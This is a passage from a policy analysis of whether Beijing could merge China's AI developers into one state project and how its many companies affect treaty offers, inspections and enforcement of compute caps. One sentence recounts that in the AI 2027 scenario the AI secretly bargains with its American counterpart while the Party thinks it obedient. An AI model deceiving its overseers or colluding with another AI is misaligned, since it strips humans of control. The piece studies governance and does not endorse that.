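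Many of the items left out China's part in the story. The timeline in the mainstream article, which ran on Sina Finance and The Paper, omitted the Chinese merger and the theft of the American model. One video, a subtitled podcast interview, ended before the discussion of the race with China. A blogger who labeled the scenario science fiction kept the race and even Taiwan, but had only 24 readers after two weeks. Most items reached few people, although the forum thread had more than 155,000 views and much franker discussion.

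The *AI 2027* website remained accessible in China, even though it depicts the end of Communist Party rule. The researchers suggest that censors focus on material that could mobilize many people, and that most of the authors censored themselves. They propose watching for three changes that might show official concern about AGI: more consistent blocking of foreign forecasts, tighter control of discussion in China, and approved messages about the country's AI ambitions.

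This is reasonable to track, but the study shows very little about what leaders think. A blogger in Hangzhou has good reasons to leave out a coup against the Party, regardless of what Xi believes about AGI. The researchers couldn't tell whether authors, editors or officials had made the cuts. The items also appeared more than a year before the supposed merger. Repeating the same searches would be more useful, since it could at least show whether anything had changed.

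### Six companies copying American models

On September 8, 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Some Americans take such accusations as evidence of a national campaign, and the House committee that heard Chan's testimony had titled its hearing "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge".

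The companies didn't need the state's help to distill American models. To distill a model, a company opens many accounts, asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Chan told the committee that American developers had traced such campaigns to networks of accounts set up to hide who was behind them. He also gave a commercial motive, since distillation saves computing power and Chinese labs are short of it. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, Chinese spies steal the weights of an American model from a guarded server.

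The accusation that six competitors each copied American models is some evidence against a merger, because it suggests that the companies were still duplicating one another's work. If the government had been directing the copying for a single project, one team could have collected the models' answers and shared them with the others. Separate copying looks more like company conduct. Evidence of a shared collection, common accounts or instructions from a ministry would point to state direction.

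Beijing has tolerated the practice, however. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to a November Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. A government can defend what its companies do without having ordered it. Officials could also have quietly encouraged all six, and the accounts alone wouldn't reveal that.

### Could Beijing hide a project?

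A project the size of the one in *AI 2027* would be very hard to hide. By February 2027 it would have more than twice Huawei's expected chip output for 2026, so Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies would notice that their chip orders had stopped arriving.

A smaller secret project is more plausible. One with 200,000 H100-equivalents, about two and a half times the capacity of Horinger, would take 23 percent of Huawei's expected output for 2026. Smuggled Nvidia chips would be easier to use unnoticed, because nobody knows where most of them are. Estimates of China's smuggled stock differ by more than twice the amount such a project would need.

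At 1 to 1.5 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, the site would draw 200 to 300 megawatts, less than many Chinese aluminum smelters use. Satellite images could show the power lines and cooling equipment, but an analyst would still have to distinguish the site from the country's many commercial data centers.

The project would also need good researchers, though perhaps not many. The engineer in Afra's interview puts the core teams behind DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models at 100 to 200 people each. If that many well-known researchers left their jobs and stopped publishing and attending conferences, their colleagues would notice. Foreigners might take longer to find out, especially now that some top staff need permission to travel.

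The easiest way to avoid these traces would be to put the secret work inside an existing company. A team at DeepSeek or Huawei could train a model for the government on the company's own chips while the company kept selling its usual products, and nobody would have to change jobs. Outsiders might miss this for a long time. But it would be a secret contract with one developer, and other developers would still be competing with that company.

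Even the Chinese state can't always keep a project secret. Reuters found out about the lithography prototype in Shenzhen, although only after the laboratory had built it. A secret AI project of 200,000 H100-equivalents would have less than a fifth of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, so it probably couldn't win a race by itself. To grow, it would need more chips and people, which would make it easier to detect. A government with such a project would probably not let its best companies keep giving away their models, but Jing (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms deepen open source push amid AI pacing debate* that Chinese companies were still pressing ahead with open-source tools in September 2026.

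### Signs of a real move to one project

The seven signs below would suggest that Beijing is building a single AGI project. Their thresholds are judgments, set well above present levels but mostly below what happens in *AI 2027*, so that a real merger would cross them before it was complete. Any one sign could have another cause. For instance, a developer might stop releasing models because it has run out of money. Three signs within a year would be strong evidence if at least one concerned chips or researchers, which any such project needs.

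| Sign | Position in December 2026 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Spread among many buyers | One developer or site receives more than half of China's new AI chips for six months |
| Largest site | Several sites near 100,000 H100-equivalents | One site passes 500,000 and is at least five times as large as the next |
| Researchers | Leading developers keep separate teams | At least 50 senior researchers from three or more leading developers join one organization within a year |
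| Model releases | Gul counts dozens of strong developers, and Osawa reports new entrants | Four of the eight leading developers release no major new model for nine months |
| Shared secrets | Companies choose what to publish | An official order, or matching accounts from three companies, that developers must give rivals unpublished weights or methods |
| State money | The national AI fund has put about 2 billion yuan into DeepSeek | The central government gives one developer more than 100 billion yuan in a year |
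| Official goals | A promise to "explore" general AI | A national document sets a date for AGI and puts one organization in charge of building it |

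## How industry structure affects Beijing's ability to commit to limits

In *AI 2027*, China asks for a treaty when it has only one advanced AI developer. Today the Chinese government would have to ask on behalf of at least eight leading developers, none of which it is known to own. If it offered to cap how capable new models from any developer in China could be, the number of developers would affect who lost from the cap, what inspectors could see, how quickly forbidden work could restart, and whether foreigners would believe the promise.

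### Who loses from a limit

A cap would cost some people a lot of money. Liang Wenfeng's two-thirds of DeepSeek was worth roughly $62 billion at the October valuation, which was based on the expectation that the company would keep building better models. Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu also depend on selling new models, while Alibaba and Tencent could fall back on shopping and games. Some of the investors who would lose money have government ties, since China Mobile has invested in DeepSeek and several cities' funds own parts of Zhipu.

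If a merger had already taken founders' companies from them, they would have no business left to defend when Beijing considered limits on AI. As the industry stands now, founders could lobby ministries before Beijing made any offer, as Baidu and others did over the chatbot rules in 2023, and Beijing might offer other countries less as a result.

But a single project would have defenders too, and they would be closer to power. Its managers would report to senior officials, the military would probably use its models, and the General Secretary would have to stop something he had started. The AI Futures Project says power in China "would not concentrate by default", but Friedman thinks this makes sense only for power over the world's leading technology. Inside China, AI could concentrate more power in the Party-state. A state project would do so more directly, giving the Party more to lose from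 a limit.

Separate companies would also lose unequal amounts. *AI 2040* would require leading companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, according to *Executive summary*, a summary by the blogger hardlyworking1. A company in fifth place might welcome that. Chinese developers that already publish their methods would give up less than American ones that keep theirs secret.

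The crackdown on technology companies that began in 2020 suggests that China's leaders can accept large losses for private shareholders. They would probably find it harder to sacrifice a project tied to their own prestige.

### What Beijing could open to inspectors

By August 2027 in the story, the CDZ contains 60 percent of China's compute, so one order from the General Secretary could give inspectors access to most of what they would need to see. In reality, inspectors would have to visit Huawei's sites at Horinger and Wuhu, VNET's at Ulanqab, DeepSeek's planned cluster and many others, whose owners have trade secrets to protect. About a third of the compute that Chinese companies used in early 2026 was abroad, where Beijing has no authority to admit inspectors.

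Monitoring equipment would not cost much more with many owners. According to Rodriguez and Cox, *AI 2040* relies on an estimate that monitoring hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. For a site as expensive as Horinger, that is $6 million to $64 million.

The contents of the sites are a bigger problem. The CDZ has China's best model and, eventually, its best researchers, so inspectors would learn a lot that Beijing wants to hide. They would also learn how to attack the CDZ, and in the story the White House has already asked the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centers.

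Friedman considers China poorly suited to truthful disclosure of anything linked to the military, and suggests starting with managed access to declared civilian clusters. China now has many civilian clusters. Beijing could open one used to answer shoppers' questions, see what the Americans learned from it, and then decide whether to open another. It could not easily make such a small first offer if most of its compute were inside one secret zone.

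### How fast work could restart

A promise to stop AI research gives little assurance if a country can resume at full speed before anyone notices. In August 2027 of the story, AIs make research ten times as fast at DeepCent and 25 times as fast at OpenBrain. A month of secret work would therefore give DeepCent ten months of ordinary progress. OpenBrain could match that in about 12 days, but only after it had discovered the work and restarted its own.

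A single project could restart training quickly, because its chips, weights and researchers would still be together under one command. Companies under a cap would presumably use their chips to serve customers instead. To resume forbidden training, they would have to take chips away from those customers, who would notice slower service or higher prices.

A restart at the CDZ, however, would be easier to recognize than one spread across several companies. If the site had shut down, satellites and inspectors would almost certainly notice 4 gigawatts of computers starting up again. Several companies could restart gradually, each saying that its computers were only serving users, and foreigners might argue for months about whether China had broken its word.

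The chips that inspectors know about are probably more dangerous here than hidden ones. Astral Codex Ten assumes that China would hide the 1.5 percent of its chips that inspectors might miss, and reports a calculation that it would take more than a decade to set off an explosion of AI progress with these alone. A government that took back the other 98.5 percent could move much faster.

*AI 2040* proposes to deter this with "mutually assured compute destruction", an arrangement in which either country can destroy the other's chips but would lose its own in return. A reader commenting on the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, points out that it is unclear how fast a country that broke the deal could gain a decisive advantage. If it took only weeks, the other government would have very little time to decide whether to destroy the violator's chips.

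### Whether foreigners would believe the promise

Governments often make promises that bind private companies. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, member states, including China, let international inspectors into private chemical plants. If Beijing owned China's only AI project, it could promise limits without having to bind a private owner. Washington would also have to bind private companies in an AI deal, because America's leading developers are private too.

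Beijing has also shown foreigners that it can stop a company it doesn't own. It made Meta give up Manus, and nobody could appeal. An American negotiator would have little reason to doubt Beijing's power to stop a company, but more reason to doubt that it knew what every company was doing. The negotiator would have less doubt about Beijing's knowledge if China had a single AI project.

A merger would also create a new problem. Leaders who can order a project to stop can also restart it and punish anyone who talks. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* thought that the two governments could probably build covert projects with more compute and knowledge than outsiders could. A merger would give Beijing much of that knowledge before any covert project began.

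Private companies make it harder for Beijing to hide a broken promise from foreigners. Zhipu and MiniMax have to report to shareholders in Hong Kong, competitors watch one another's releases, and customers notice when a service changes. But none of these people could overrule the Party, so having many companies does not create the "externally credible limits on Party discretion" that Friedman lists among the things China is badly equipped to provide.

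### The failed overture of August 2027, run again

In August 2027 of the story, American diplomats consider what an AI arms control treaty might look like. They ask whether the two countries could avoid nuclear war if AI upset deterrence, and whether both could halt research if someone found AIs going rogue. They think past nuclear treaties could be a starting point, but nothing comes of it.

The table shows two versions of this episode. In the second, China's AI industry is divided among competing companies, as in late 2026, and the rest of the story is unchanged, including China's 10 percent share of the world's compute.

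| Step | DeepCent as the only developer | The industry of 2026 | Does the step change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing sees that it is losing | DeepCent is two months behind, with about half of OpenBrain's compute | Each company has only part of that compute and is probably further behind | Yes, Beijing has more reason to want a treaty |
| Beijing settles its position | Some officials suggest another theft, others action against Taiwan | Founders, investors and cities also try to influence the decision | Yes, it probably takes longer |
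| Beijing drafts an offer | It can offer to stop DeepCent | It has to offer a rule for all developers | Yes, the offer needs a definition |
| China approaches American diplomats | It asks for an arms control treaty | It asks for the same thing | No |
| Washington decides | It prefers to extend its lead | It has an even larger lead to extend | No |
| Result | No treaty | No treaty | No |

The biggest change is in what Beijing can offer. Leaders with one project can offer to stop it without saying exactly what makes a model dangerous. With many companies, they would need a rule clear enough for Moonshot and Meituan to tell whether it covered their next models. Such a rule would take longer to write but might produce a better treaty. Even in the story, a quarter of China's compute is outside DeepCent's control, and an offer to stop DeepCent would not limit how that compute is used.

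Washington's refusal doesn't depend on how many developers China has. In the scenario, when DeepCent is three months behind in November and the General Secretary offers far more, OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" They could ask the same thing if China had eight weaker companies instead. Something similar happened with China's actual industry. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged AI safeguards at a White House summit in September 2026 while Trump resisted curbs.

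The Pentagon would find it harder to plan a strike, one alternative to a treaty, if China's compute were spread over many sites, some of them in Malaysia, than if most of it were in one place. A treaty might then look better by comparison. But Washington would consider a strike only if it feared losing the AI race, and it would have less reason to fear that if the Chinese companies were further behind.

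### *AI 2040*'s deal and its critics

In *AI 2040*, the American president wants a deal, so the number of Chinese developers starts to matter. In one episode, Xi makes a promise on a company's behalf. In 2031, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning on the job. Other countries soon hear of it, because companies have to share their research. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want a ban, since testing a model before release means little if it can pick up new abilities afterwards. The president calls Xi, and after they bargain, threaten and yell, Xi agrees to ban the method if the United States does too.

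In the scenario, the company loses a potentially very valuable discovery in a phone call between the president and Xi. In the real industry, its founder and investors would presumably try to reach Xi first.

In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn (2026) quotes this episode to argue that the plan is incomplete. The plan explains in detail how each country would control its own companies and how either could destroy the other's compute, but it has no procedure for deciding what to ban when the two governments disagree. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, by contrast, is meant to produce different results from those a stronger country could get by threats.

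1a3orn expects governments to hesitate before signing a deal that gives them no option between protesting and destroying the other's chips. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. Warnings of dangerous AI would instead come from experts who are notorious for disagreeing, so each government would worry that the other might destroy its chips for reasons unrelated to the danger.

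A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and still thought its choice was best. The team would accept a better procedure if someone proposed a workable one, and thought even its loose arrangement would be better than no deal. 1a3orn answered that governments might not adopt the arrangement at all because it is so loose. The team's reply doesn't resolve this objection, since the arrangement can't help unless governments adopt it. The looseness is a more serious problem when there are many companies, because any of them could make the next discovery that requires another call between the two presidents.

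1a3orn also doubts that China would see any need for the deal, because the American lead in AI was perhaps eight months, while China led in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and much else. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026.

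The team member conceded that the argument for China wanting a deal would be much weaker if China caught up, or if its leaders didn't realize that a gap of a few months could be fatal. But the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, because the side that is behind generally does.

The number of developers could affect how well China's leaders judge the gap. Today they can compare public models from many companies. The managers of a secret state project would largely be reporting on their own work, and they might exaggerate their success to keep their jobs or the danger to get more chips.

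Friedman objects that the plan treats the ability to detect violations as if it made the agreement politically feasible. Monitoring can reveal that a country has broken a rule, but it gives neither government a reason to keep accepting the rule as leaders and the balance of power change. He notes that the project itself estimates a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The project also admits that core work on inspection and monitoring has not started or is not on track.

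He also thinks the plan requires each country to have the other's strengths as well as its own. China can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly, but it is much less suited to independent audits. The United States has stronger legal institutions but less power to reorganize private companies quickly.

Under the plan, some Chinese data centers would be in Canada and some American ones in Mongolia, where the rival could destroy them. Friedman fears that this would tempt each side to strike first during a false alarm. As China's industry is now structured, companies such as Alibaba might own the Chinese sites in Canada and would have strong reason to urge restraint. A state project would have no owner outside the government to do that.

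Friedman accepts that the plan is a recommendation, but objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political conditions the policy needs. His objection is convincing as a criticism of how suddenly the deal arrives, but weaker against smaller agreements, which he favors himself. He would start with narrow duties, concessions that either side could reverse, and a third party to settle disputes. These measures would also help with the gap that 1a3orn identified.

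### What 17 companies promised in 2024

In December 2024, DeepSeek and 16 other Chinese companies jointly signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares these with the commitments that a mostly Western group of companies made in Seoul that May. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign the Seoul commitments. In the December document, the Chinese companies promised to test their models for severe dangers by attacking them as an adversary might, to be open about what the models could do, and to organize themselves internally for safety.

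The state helped bring the signatories together. A think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced the commitments, and an industry alliance guided by the ministry led the work. So Beijing did not need to own the 17 companies, many of them rivals, to get them to sign the same text.

The Chinese commitments were less demanding than the Seoul ones on dangerous abilities. In Seoul, companies agreed to set red lines for such abilities and to say what they would do if a model crossed them. The Chinese text focused more on protecting data and infrastructure and on the safety of open-source models. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

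He thought the commitments might lead to regulation, because the same alliance's work in 2019 and 2020 had prepared the way for rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The commitments have not led to a cap on training. It is harder to judge how well the companies kept them, since a promise to test a model doesn't require any particular result.

In July 2026, Hajdari reported that, according to industry observers, many Chinese labs lacked the computing power for extensive safety training and had concentrated on raw capability. This suggests that the commitments had not changed many companies' priorities, though it doesn't prove that any of the 17 broke a promise. A single project could have made the same promise with one signature, but outsiders would have had no other Chinese developer to compare it with.

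### The Trump-Xi talks of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. The first meeting, in Beijing in May, included talks on AI but ended with nothing signed, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). In September they agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

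The US and Chinese leaders agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety at their third meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). However, neither government published written terms.

The most specific result concerned the military. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that both sides agreed not to launch any major military operation without a human being involved. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this would work. Xi can make such a promise without consulting companies because the Party commands China's armed forces, and the promise would not restrict what DeepSeek and Alibaba train.

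A guardrail for developers would need more exact language. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News. In these talks, then, the term doesn't necessarily mean AI that is far better than the best people. The leaders discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without defining it, BigGo Finance reported. The head of a single state project could ask Xi what he had agreed to, but dozens of competing companies would need a written threshold.

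The Shenzhen talks between Trump and Xi are weak evidence that divisions within China's AI industry prevent Beijing from making promises, because the visible disputes were between the two governments. Chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Bessent's comments suggest that Washington may hold Beijing responsible for Chinese companies whether or not the state owns them. AsiaOne reported that he told CNBC American labs had to stay ahead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. Private companies build most of China's leading models, but he described the models as a danger from China. If other American officials think the same way, they would blame Beijing for any Chinese company that broke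 a limit, even if Beijing hadn't known about it. Beijing therefore has a reason to promise only what it can make its companies do.

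## How industry structure affects Beijing's ability to enforce limits

A limit on AI could fail inside China either because a company broke it without the government knowing or because the government broke it without other countries knowing. Chinese regulators and police would have to catch the company. They would be very unlikely to expose their own government, so foreign inspectors, spies and any Chinese insiders willing to talk would have to detect its violations.

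A single state project should nearly end evasion, because no rival developers would be left to evade the limits. It should also make cheating by the state easier, because the government would already control the best models and researchers. An industry of many companies should make evasion easier and cheating by the state harder. One way to test this is to take a specific limit and work through how Beijing would enforce it under each structure.

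### A cap on training compute

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, drafted such a limit in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades. They presented a shorter version of the paper at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI).

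The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data center, and smaller runs need no approval. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek's R1, from January 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 operations, so under the cap no Chinese company could legally train a model on that scale again.

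Outsiders can't see operations, so the draft controls chips. Any group of connected chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Large data centers can stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters may have to move their chips into shared buildings and use them remotely. Owners keep their chips in both cases, so Beijing could apply the cap without nationalizing anything.

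An H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 10^15 8-bit operations per second, which gives a simple formula:

seconds to reach the cap = 10^24 ÷ (H100-equivalents × 10^15)

Sixteen H100s would need about two years. The table applies the same formula to larger clusters, ignoring the time lost coordinating the chips. The last column shows the draft's timetable for finding clusters of each size.

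| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Time to reach the cap | When authorities should have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The CDZ in February 2027 of *AI 2027* | 2 million | 8 minutes | Day 1 |
| Huawei's Horinger site | 81,000 | 3.5 hours | Day 1 |
| A large smuggled order | 2,000 | 6 days | Day 10 |
| A common smuggled order | 300 | 39 days | Day 100 |
| The largest cluster that needs no monitoring | 16 | 2 years | Not required |

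The draft is slightly inconsistent about small clusters. Its main text gives governments 120 days to find and register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, but its timetable allows two years for those below 100. On day 121, China would probably be in breach because of unregistered clusters at university laboratories and small startups, even if nobody in Beijing had decided to cheat.

Scher and colleagues also rate methods for finding chips, with separate ratings for governments searching their own territory and for countries checking on each other. Police can pose as chip buyers to catch a smuggler, but a foreign government can't easily do that inside China. Whistleblowers and electricity records are more useful against a government that is hiding something. So a country could be good at stopping evasion and still give other countries little protection against cheating by its own government.

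### One developer and one main site

In February 2027 of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, DeepCent is the only company in China with the researchers to train a leading model, and it has 2 million H100-equivalents in the Centralized Development Zone. If the cap took effect then, Party leaders could give the order to one set of managers. Inspectors would need their best equipment at only one site, but they would have to monitor the chips there continuously because the site could pass the cap in minutes.

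However, the chip rule covers everyone who owns chips, including companies that have never trained a language model. The scenario's figures imply that China has another 3 million H100-equivalents outside the CDZ at that point, many of them running shopping sites and social networks. Estimates for all of the real China in early 2026 are lower, at 1.8 to 2.4 million. Inspectors would still have to check the data centers outside the CDZ after the developers merged. Those data centers would be less dangerous, though, because the best researchers would be in the CDZ, and the people left at a shopping company would struggle to train anything close to the frontier.

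Evasion could also start inside the project, with DeepCent's managers exceeding the cap and hiding it from the leadership, particularly if their careers depended on results. No Chinese competitor would be there to point out that DeepCent's latest model was suspiciously good. In both endings of *AI 2027*, the worst evader is the AI itself, which secretly bargains with its American counterpart while the Party believes it is obedient.

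Cheating by the state would be easier in most respects. The government already decides where new chips go, so it could send some to an undeclared site before signing an agreement. It could also move a few hundred researchers there without attracting much attention, because they would already have dropped out of public life.

The accounts would be easier to check, though. If more than 80 percent of new chips are supposed to go to one site, inspectors can compare the number of chips the factories make with the number that arrive. Scher and colleagues expect even a classified program to have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. With hundreds of buyers, inspectors would need many more records to notice that 50,000 chips were missing.

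### What inspectors would have to check in the real industry

No public source counts all of China's AI data centers, but the country's total compute sets an upper limit. China has 2.4 million H100-equivalents, enough for at most 240 sites with 10,000 or more each. The real number must be lower, because some sites are much larger and many chips are in small clusters. The same calculation gives a maximum of 300 such sites outside the CDZ in *AI 2027*.

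| To be checked | *AI 2027*, February 2027 | China in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers | 1 | At least 8; Anthropic counts 13 top labs and Gul dozens of competitive companies |
| Main operators of data centers | DeepCent, plus other chip owners | Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu, China Mobile, China Telecom, VNET and many local centers |
| Largest known sites | 1, with 2 million H100-equivalents | 3, with roughly 100,000 each |
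| Other sites above 10,000 | At most 300 | At most about 240 |
| Sellers of smuggled chips | Not given | Reporters found 70 to 100 in 2024 |
| Compute rented abroad | Not mentioned | About a third of what Chinese companies use |

A few hundred sites is a manageable number to inspect. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. But nuclear inspectors mostly account for material, while AI inspectors also have to find out what chips are computing.

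At the big companies' data centers, the main difficulty would be knowing what the chips are used for. Beijing could easily make Alibaba register its chips, but Alibaba might use the same chips to answer customers' queries in the afternoon and train a model at night. Scher and colleagues think secure chips that can report their own use are probably two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would need regular physical access to the machines.

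The state telecom companies' sites would be the quickest to register, because the government appoints the people who run them. A developer renting from several of these sites might try to divide its experiments into pieces too small to require approval. One large training run would be harder to divide, because the connections between sites are slow. The telecom sites would be convenient for a government that wanted to cheat, since officials could both use the machines and write the reports about them.

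Smuggled chips are much harder to find. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 figure is about a third of the compute in the country and well above ChinaTalk's estimate. One seller told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

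Selling these chips inside China isn't illegal, according to Epoch AI, so Beijing has had little reason to keep a list of buyers. It would need one to enforce a cap. But a buyer who registered would be giving American inspectors evidence about a smuggling network, and Chinese officials might not want Washington to have it either. An amnesty would help, and so would paying owners who hand in their chips, as Scher and colleagues suggest.

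A company with 300 smuggled H100s could exceed the cap in 39 days, but it would still be far from the frontier. A training run 100 times larger would take it more than ten years. Small evaders therefore matter less than you would expect from their number, as long as dangerous models still need a lot of compute.

Each year, developers have needed about a third as much compute as the year before to reach a given level of ability. At that rate, the threshold for monitoring would have to fall from 16 H100-equivalents to fewer than 2 within two years to give the same protection. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban some research into better training methods.

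Enforcing a research ban would probably depend more on industry structure than enforcing the chip rule does. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to do the banned research. In *AI 2027*, the best Chinese researchers eventually live in one guarded compound. In reality, they work for dozens of employers, many of which publish their methods to attract customers and recruits.

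Beijing's lack of authority over computers rented abroad matters less than it might seem. If Malaysia joined the agreement, it would have to monitor the machines in Johor no matter who rented them. A Chinese company could then evade the cap there only if the Malaysian authorities were careless or deliberately ignored violations. The draft would also deny chips to countries that stayed out.

The state could also cheat in an industry like this. ChinaTalk's Irene Zhang thinks it would be easy to hide a model "in plain sight" while so many companies are training and running AI. Competitors might notice signs of such a project, but they would have to be brave to tell a foreign inspector.

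### Models that are already public

Officials can stop most violations of a training cap partway by cutting the power, seizing the chips and deleting the model. These measures don't work once a company has published the weights. Beijing would immediately catch a company that published a forbidden model, but anyone who had already downloaded the weights would have a complete copy that neither the company nor Beijing could take back.

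On the open path of ChinaTalk's scenario, security specialists don't find out what Z.ai's fictional model can do until days after its release. American officials see no point in banning a file that people can share directly with one another, and by then even excellent Chinese enforcement would achieve little.

Scher and colleagues accept that existing open models will stay in use. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and many of the weights were public. The draft instead limits further training of such a model to 10^23 operations. The chip rule doesn't support this limit very well, because sixteen H100s, which need no monitoring, would reach 10^23 operations in about 73 days.

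The same 16 chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte, so it would just fit. The owner of a small, legal cluster could therefore run a very large open model, although not for many users at once.

A single state project would have little reason to publish its best weights, so in this respect the industry in *AI 2027* would be easier to control. To control the real industry, Beijing would have to stop each release beforehand. Its draft export controls begin to set up a system for this by requiring registration, but officials let DeepSeek and MiniMax register within a week. To enforce a limit on what models can do, officials would first need to test each one for dangerous abilities, which takes longer and requires expertise that is mostly inside the companies.

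How much this matters depends on the limit. *AI 2040* bans the release of further advanced open models, but a member of the AI Futures Project told the blogger 1a3orn that the plan would still work reasonably well without the ban. That is plausible if a cap on capabilities already prevents the most dangerous models from being built. A covert project could still start from open models and use all of its hidden compute to improve them.

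### The ban on cryptocurrency mining

China has tried before to stop private owners from using specialized chips for one purpose, bitcoin mining. Miners run machines that compete to solve a mathematical puzzle, and the winner receives new coins. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a university research group, China had about 75 percent of the world's bitcoin mining power in September 2019 and 46 percent in April 2021.

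In May 2021, a committee of the State Council called for a crackdown on Bitcoin mining. Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Sichuan and other provinces then closed mines or cut off their electricity. The world's Bitcoin mining power fell by about half within weeks, so the closures were real. Cambridge's estimate of China's share dropped to zero for July and August.

China's share of Bitcoin mining then jumped to 22 percent in September 2021 and was still 21 percent in January 2022. Cambridge's researchers, who locate miners by their internet addresses, concluded that many Chinese miners had probably never stopped and had used foreign relay servers to hide their location. Since the worldwide total had recovered by then, something like half of China's earlier mining had survived or returned. In late 2025, the industry tracker Hashrate Index put China's share at about 14 percent.

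Some local officials had protected the miners. Xiao Yi, a former Party secretary of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, had given a mining company money and electricity since 2017. State media reported that he had local departments falsify statistics to disguise the company's power use. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for bribery and for abusing his power to support the company. A mayor who has spent years attracting an AI data center might be tempted to do something similar, though Xiao's sentence would be a strong deterrent.

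AI developers would have more trouble hiding than the cryptocurrency miners did. A mining machine works alone and needs only a slow internet connection, so an owner can put ten in a barn and ten more beside a small dam. Training a large model is much slower when the chips are scattered. Mining also pays immediately, while a secretly trained model earns nothing until someone uses it, and that use might reveal that it exists.

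In another way, the cap would be harder to enforce than the mining ban. Beijing banned all mining, so any building full of mining machines was a violation, and a high electricity bill was good evidence of one. Under a training cap, most AI data centers would stay open, and a site that broke the rules could use the same amount of electricity as one that was answering customers' questions.

The ban is therefore reasonable evidence that Beijing could shut down large clusters quickly, but that small ones would survive for years. Surviving miners did little harm to Beijing's aims because each produced only a few coins, but a single surviving AI developer might defeat a cap if it had the right chips and a good enough method.

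### The crackdown on internet platforms

Beijing's campaign against China's internet companies from 2020 to 2022 is better evidence about large developers. In November 2020, regulators stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. In April 2021, they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for pressing merchants to sell only on its sites. Alibaba accepted the penalty and promised to comply.

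The ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York at the end of June 2021, although regulators had reportedly suggested that it wait. Within days, the Cyberspace Administration barred it from signing up new users and ordered app stores to remove its app. The next year, Didi left the New York exchange and paid a fine of 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) for misusing customers' data.

These cases leave little doubt that Beijing can punish a famous company quickly and severely, and the memory of them probably still affects AI developers. A ChinaTalk writer expects developers to tell regulators informally about a dangerous new ability before releasing a model, for fear of a crackdown if they don't. This fear could partly make up for the government's lack of inspectors.

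But both companies had been breaking the rules for years. Regulators traced Alibaba's conduct back to 2015 and said Didi's violations had lasted seven years. Alibaba's merchants and competitors had complained publicly about its demands, so regulators already had information about them. They acted when the leadership made enforcement a priority. A secret training run would have far fewer witnesses, and Beijing might not have years to act.

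The leaders also relaxed the campaign when the economy weakened. A cap on training would have to last through several such shifts in priorities, and it would become more expensive every year as new chips and better methods increased what companies could earn by breaking it. The crackdown is good evidence that Beijing can make Alibaba obey an order, but weaker evidence that it would keep enforcing the order for ten years.

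### How large a hidden project could be

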